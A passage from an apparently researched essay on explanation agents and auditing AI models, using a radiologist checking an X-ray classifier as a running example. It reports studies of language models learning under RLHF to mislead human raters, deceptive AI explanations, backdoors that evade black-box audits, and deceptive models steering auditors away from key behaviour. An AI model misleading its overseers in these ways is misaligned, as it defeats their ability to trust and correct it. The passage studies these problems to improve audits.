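Part of the large gain from reasoning comes from simulators doing the task themselves. When the simulator read reasoning by Llama 3, its accuracy rose by 24.0 points for Llama 3's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore did not depend on the simulator predicting the same model that wrote the reasoning. In one case, a question was about an "Office of Eastern Medicine", but the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. The reasoning included this mismatch,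 which would help a simulator predict any model that reads carefully.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, compares explanations made of highlighted words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases. Pairs of phrases did best on most of the properties tested, which included simulatability, and Sun suggests combining the types in future work. Elsewhere in the thesis, Sun found that training a model to do better on one measure of faithful reasoning often failed to improve its results on others, so rewarding an agent for a higher simulator score may not make its explanations better in other ways.

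Karvonen and colleagues gave strong simulators three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved the simulators' predictions compared with reading the conversation alone.

### Would the gains carry over to people?

Nobody appears to have shown yet that language models can stand in for the auditor during training. The gains from Counterfactual Simulation Training and Self-CTRL come from tests with language models, and a limited search as of December 2026 found no experiment that tested either method's explanations on people. In the closest evidence, from Hong and Roth, human participants gained about 2 points from GPT-4's ordinary explanations, while language-model judges appeared to gain far more.

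People differ from simulators in ways that could make the gains smaller. A simulator has the whole explanation available when it predicts, but an auditor may skim 130 words of reasoning or forget a rule before she needs it. She may also reject a correct explanation because it conflicts with what she believes about X-rays. But people might benefit more than simulators from explanations of an unfamiliar task, because they can't do the task themselves.

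Self-CTRL would be fairly easy to test on people because its rules are only two or three sentences long. One group could read rules written before explanation training, a second could read rules written afterwards, and a third could read none. Everyone would then predict which borderline requests the model refuses. With 50 people per group and 20 predictions per person, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be about 2 points if the answers were independent. Even a gain of 10 points, far smaller than Gemini's, would be easy to detect.

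An agent that adapts to its listener has to learn which explanation corrects which mistake, so the simulator used to train it must also make the same mistakes as people and revise its predictions for similar reasons. Hong and Roth's language-model judge matched people's predictions only about 60% of the time, so an agent trained with it might learn to correct misunderstandings that radiologists don't have.

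## Can an auditor predict the model well and still be misled?

Yes, a radiologist auditing a classifier can predict every output in a test correctly and still miss a rare failure, or be wrong about why the classifier gives its outputs. She may also find the explanations more convincing than she should, and they may come from the company that wants to sell the classifier to her hospital.

### What twelve correct predictions rule out

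Suppose the radiologist predicts the outputs on a random sample of twelve X-rays from the hospital's records and gets them all right. Let d be the share of all such X-rays on which her prediction would differ from the classifier's output. The chance of a perfect score is

(1 − d)¹²

If d were 22%, this chance would be about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect score rules out only disagreement above about 22%, so she might still mispredict one X-ray in five.

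For n correct predictions and no mistakes, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3 ÷ n when n is large.

| Correct predictions, no mistakes | Highest disagreement still plausible |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One mistake would raise the number needed for a 1% limit from about 300 to about 470. Repeating the test on the same twelve images, as Yeung and colleagues did, doesn't lower the limit.

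Even a d of 1% can hide a serious problem. Suppose 2% of patients have a pacemaker, and the radiologist mispredicts the model's output on half of their X-rays but on no others. Then d is 1%, and she has an 89% chance of a perfect score on twelve random images.

The calculation also assumes that the test is a random sample of the images the classifier will receive, which is rarely true. Yeung and colleagues deliberately filled half of their test with the classifier's mistakes. A hospital's records come from past patients and equipment. For systems that accept almost any input, such as language models, it isn't clear what a random sample would be. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that evaluators have to pick relevant inputs by rules of thumb, which biases the results.

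The best way to address this objection is to choose some cases on purpose. If the radiologist suspects a problem with pacemakers, she can ask for twelve X-rays that show one. Her chance of predicting all twelve correctly is 1 in 4,096, compared with 89% on the random test. A random sample would need about 600 images to include twelve pacemakers. She still needs a random sample as well, because the chosen cases reveal little about her overall rate of disagreement.

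The auditor can also make new cases by editing old ones. Karvonen and colleagues ran 5 to 15 such experiments on each odd response from a language model, for roughly $1–2 per response. If an explanation states a rule, the test should include inputs on both sides of it, and Pres and colleagues recommend adding some where the data has too few. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) measures how varied the edited inputs are on which an explanation helps people predict the model's output, and how often those predictions are right. Without the measure of variety, an explanation could score well by helping only with near copies of the original input.

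But an auditor can only choose cases to test for problems she has thought of. Casper and colleagues warn that tests of inputs and outputs are unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Such a trigger would probably not appear in 300 random X-rays or in twelve X-rays showing pacemakers.

### The right output for the wrong reason

An explanation can let an auditor predict every output without being faithful to what caused them, if two features always occur together.

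Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an auditor can predict a model perfectly and still be misled. In their example, each input has two features, x₁ and x₂, which are equal in all the data. The model outputs 1 when x₂ is at least 0. An explanation that uses x₁ instead of x₂ reproduces every output in the data, so an auditor who relied on it would have a simulatability score of 1. If x₁ is an acceptable basis for the decision and x₂ is not, she would also approve a model she ought to reject.

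Suppose that in one hospital's X-rays, every infected patient has one style of side marker and every uninfected patient has another. The classifier relies entirely on the marker, but the radiologist thinks it relies on the lungs. She correctly predicts its outputs for 100 infected and 100 uninfected patients. The hospital then switches to the uninfected patients' marker style for everyone. The classifier now labels all 200 patients uninfected, but she still expects it to detect the 100 infections, so her score falls from 1 to 0.5.

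An auditor therefore needs to know the cause of the model's outputs if conditions are likely to change, if someone has to repair the model, or if some reasons are unacceptable in themselves, such as a defendant's race in a bail decision. Casper and colleagues note that in some places, including the European Union, people harmed by automated decisions may have a legal right to an explanation. An explanation that merely happens to match the outputs would not satisfy that right. If the radiologist only wants to know which of next week's X-rays to check twice, and nothing about the X-rays is changing, accurate predictions may be enough.

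Simulatability is a better test than this objection suggests if it includes inputs that don't occur naturally. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's example, the auditor could set x₁ to 1 and x₂ to −1. The explanation implies an output of 1, but the model outputs 0. Swapping the side markers on X-rays works the same way. A false account of the cause will often produce wrong predictions once the test separates features that usually occur together.

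This requires the auditor to know which features to separate and to be able to change one without changing others. For example, an image editor that adds fluid to the lungs may also enlarge the heart. Testing outputs also can't distinguish two models that respond identically to every test input, even if they would respond differently to other inputs.

### Do misleading explanations work on people?

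Lakkaraju and Bastani tested this with 41 law students, all somewhat familiar with bail decisions. The researchers built a model that used race and gender to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. Each student saw either the model's real rules or one of three explanations, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Share of outputs it reproduced | Students who trusted the model |
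|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation that mentioned race and gender | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation without race or gender | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation without race or gender, but with relevant criminal history | 98.2% | 88% |

The researchers had warned students that the explanations described correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently didn't keep them from being misled. Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but a gap as large as the one between 9.1% and 70% is unlikely to be chance. The students didn't predict any outputs, so the experiment doesn't measure how well they could predict the model, but it does show that an explanation that predicts about 98% of a model's outputs can lead people to approve a model they would reject if they knew its rules.

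Another six students could explore different explanations of the same model interactively, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted it. If 70% of such students would normally have trusted it, at most one in a group of six would do so about 1% of the time. Letting auditors ask questions may be a good defence, but it depends on auditors asking the right questions and the program giving truthful answers.

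A much larger experiment tested explanations of facts rather than of a model. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people each rated the truth of 20 news headlines or trivia statements. After each rating, an AI system labeled the statement true or false, with or without an explanation, and people could revise their rating. About half of the AI's verdicts were deliberately wrong. Wrong verdicts influenced people more when they came with explanations, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones.

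Doing well on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people from being misled, and neither did having less trust in AI. Explanations were less credible when their reasons did not support the verdict, so checking the logic may help. But it wouldn't help against the misleading bail explanations, which were consistent with nearly all of the model's outputs.

An explanation can also have too much influence even when nobody intends to deceive. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to make simulated hiring decisions with advice from an AI. In the second half, participants could see how well each candidate's personality fitted the job, and the researchers told them that the AI could not. Participants made their own decision before seeing the advice and earned money for correct answers.

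In that half, people's final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time if they saw only its recommendation, and about 81.5% if they also saw its reasoning, whether brief or extensive. The extra information improved accuracy by 18.2 points for people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 for those who saw brief reasoning, and 15.0 for those who saw extensive reasoning. Part of this difference may come from the first half, when the reasoning led people to follow good advice slightly more often and so left them less room to improve. Still, the result suggests that a radiologist who knows something about a patient that the classifier doesn't could be less likely to use it after reading the classifier's reasons.

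### What happens when approval is the reward?

These experiments tested existing explanations, but an agent that learns from approval could find persuasive ones without anyone intending it to. Lahav and colleagues' reward for doctors' trust carries this risk, and HEX's restriction to expected features carries a similar one. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* found no correlation between how plausible an explanation seemed and how well people could use it to predict the model, so rewarding plausibility may not improve understanding.

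The best-known experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually with a second model that imitates their ratings. Wen and colleagues trained language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the programs, they rewarded passing two simple tests, to imitate human checking. People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five people had three minutes for each story answer, and ten students had ten minutes for each program.

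| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, so people's approval rose mainly because they accepted more mistakes. People spent at least as long on the later outputs, so they weren't being careless.

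Later work raises serious doubts about the training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that, in about 86–88% of the examples, the model didn't have the text it needed to answer the question. The program that calculated the reward never received the story, so it could not favour correct answers. The code also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems.

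Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two story settings with full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with a final accuracy of about 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, it learned to do little better than guess. They did not repeat the human study, so we don't know whether people would also accept more of the retrained model's mistakes. They agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the original results show how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

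That seems right, because a model in ordinary training can often earn approval by giving a correct answer. The flawed version may be closer to an explanation agent rewarded for the auditor's trust. If she can't check what the agent tells her, a true explanation earns no more reward than an equally convincing false one.

Rewarding correct predictions removes much of this incentive, since the program compares each prediction with the model's real output. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the trained model became more accurate, and people accepted its wrong answers far less often than those of the models trained on imitated approval. But a reward for predictions doesn't require the explanation to be true. A distorted explanation, like the exaggerated tilt indicator in Lunar Lander, would earn the full reward if it led the auditor to correct predictions.

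The auditor should also be tested after the agent's help has ended. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations with an AI made people 21% better at judging news items, but their performance on new items without the AI fell by 15.3% over time. An agent that persuades an auditor of the right answer in each case may likewise leave her no better at finding it herself.

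### Who supplies the explainer?

A company that wants to pass an audit may also provide the explanation agent, choose the test cases and decide what the auditor can see. It could then mislead the auditor without lying, because an agent that explains only the cases in which the classifier relies on the lungs could be accurate every time. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test cases can correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

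How well an auditor can check for this depends on her access to the system. Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access, which the table applies to the X-ray classifier.

| Access | What the auditor can use | What she could do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Any input and its output | Swap a side marker and run the classifier again |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities | See whether the marker changes the probability even when the output stays the same |
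| White-box | All of the internals, including the ability to retrain the model | Look for the parts of the network that respond to markers |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results | Find out that the infected and uninfected patients' X-rays came from different sources |

Outside-the-box access, which includes information about the training data, might have been the quickest way to find the problem with the COVID-19 classifiers. But in January 2024, Casper and colleagues found that outside audits of the leading AI systems had relied mainly on black-box access, as far as was publicly known. They argue that rigorous audits also need outside-the-box access and white-box access to the model's internals, and that auditors should report what access they had. Developers may object that wider access exposes their models to theft. One solution is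 to let auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's computers without being able to copy the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access. It treats this access as the minimum for an informative audit because querying a system provides direct evidence about it, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than stronger access. Queries are also easy to repeat. An auditor with black-box access can check an explanation agent's claims with inputs she chose herself and kept secret from the developer. Her results apply to real use only if she queries the same version that the hospital will run.

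Access to the internals doesn't guarantee a better explanation either. Three tools for reading a model's internals failed in tests by Karvonen and colleagues. The tools usually detected both the feature that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but rarely connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where there was one. Similar tools had been useful in earlier experiments on models trained to hide a particular quirk, so such tools may be better at exposing something that doesn't belong in a conversation than at explaining a response to something that does. The simulators in the study also couldn't alter the internals and watch what happened, which white-box access would permit.

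### The case for a cooperative explainer

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) argues for "agentic interpretability", in which a language model helps a user form a better mental model of it. The model explains itself over several turns of conversation, takes the initiative and keeps track of what the user understands. This is close to Yeung and colleagues' idea, except that the explainer is the model itself and can say anything instead of choosing from eight explanations.

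Kim and colleagues argue that an explainer that knows nothing about its listener is inefficient, because it has to guess what she needs or tell her everything. They also think that people need to keep up with models that may come to know things no human does. They imagine a chess program that teaches a player an unfamiliar strategy through puzzles slightly beyond her current ability. To test whether such teaching works, they propose asking people to predict how the model would judge new examples, which is a form of simulatability.

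They concede that this approach depends on the model's cooperation. A deceptive model could steer the conversation away from the behaviour an auditor most needs to know about, and even a long conversation may miss important behaviour. They think inspecting the model's internals is better suited to high-stakes safety work, such as auditing a model for hidden goals. Honest models can also mislead, because they often don't know why they behave as they do.

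Kim and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by questioning a model while changing its internals. To test the model's explanation that a certain component detects sarcasm, for example, researchers could switch the component off and check whether the model still recognises sarcasm. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with each result. The paper reports no experiment on this proposal.

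An X-ray classifier can't deceive anyone in conversation, so any deception would have to come from the separate agent that explains it or from the company behind that agent. A radiologist could still use such an agent to learn what to look for, if she can run the classifier on X-rays she chooses herself.
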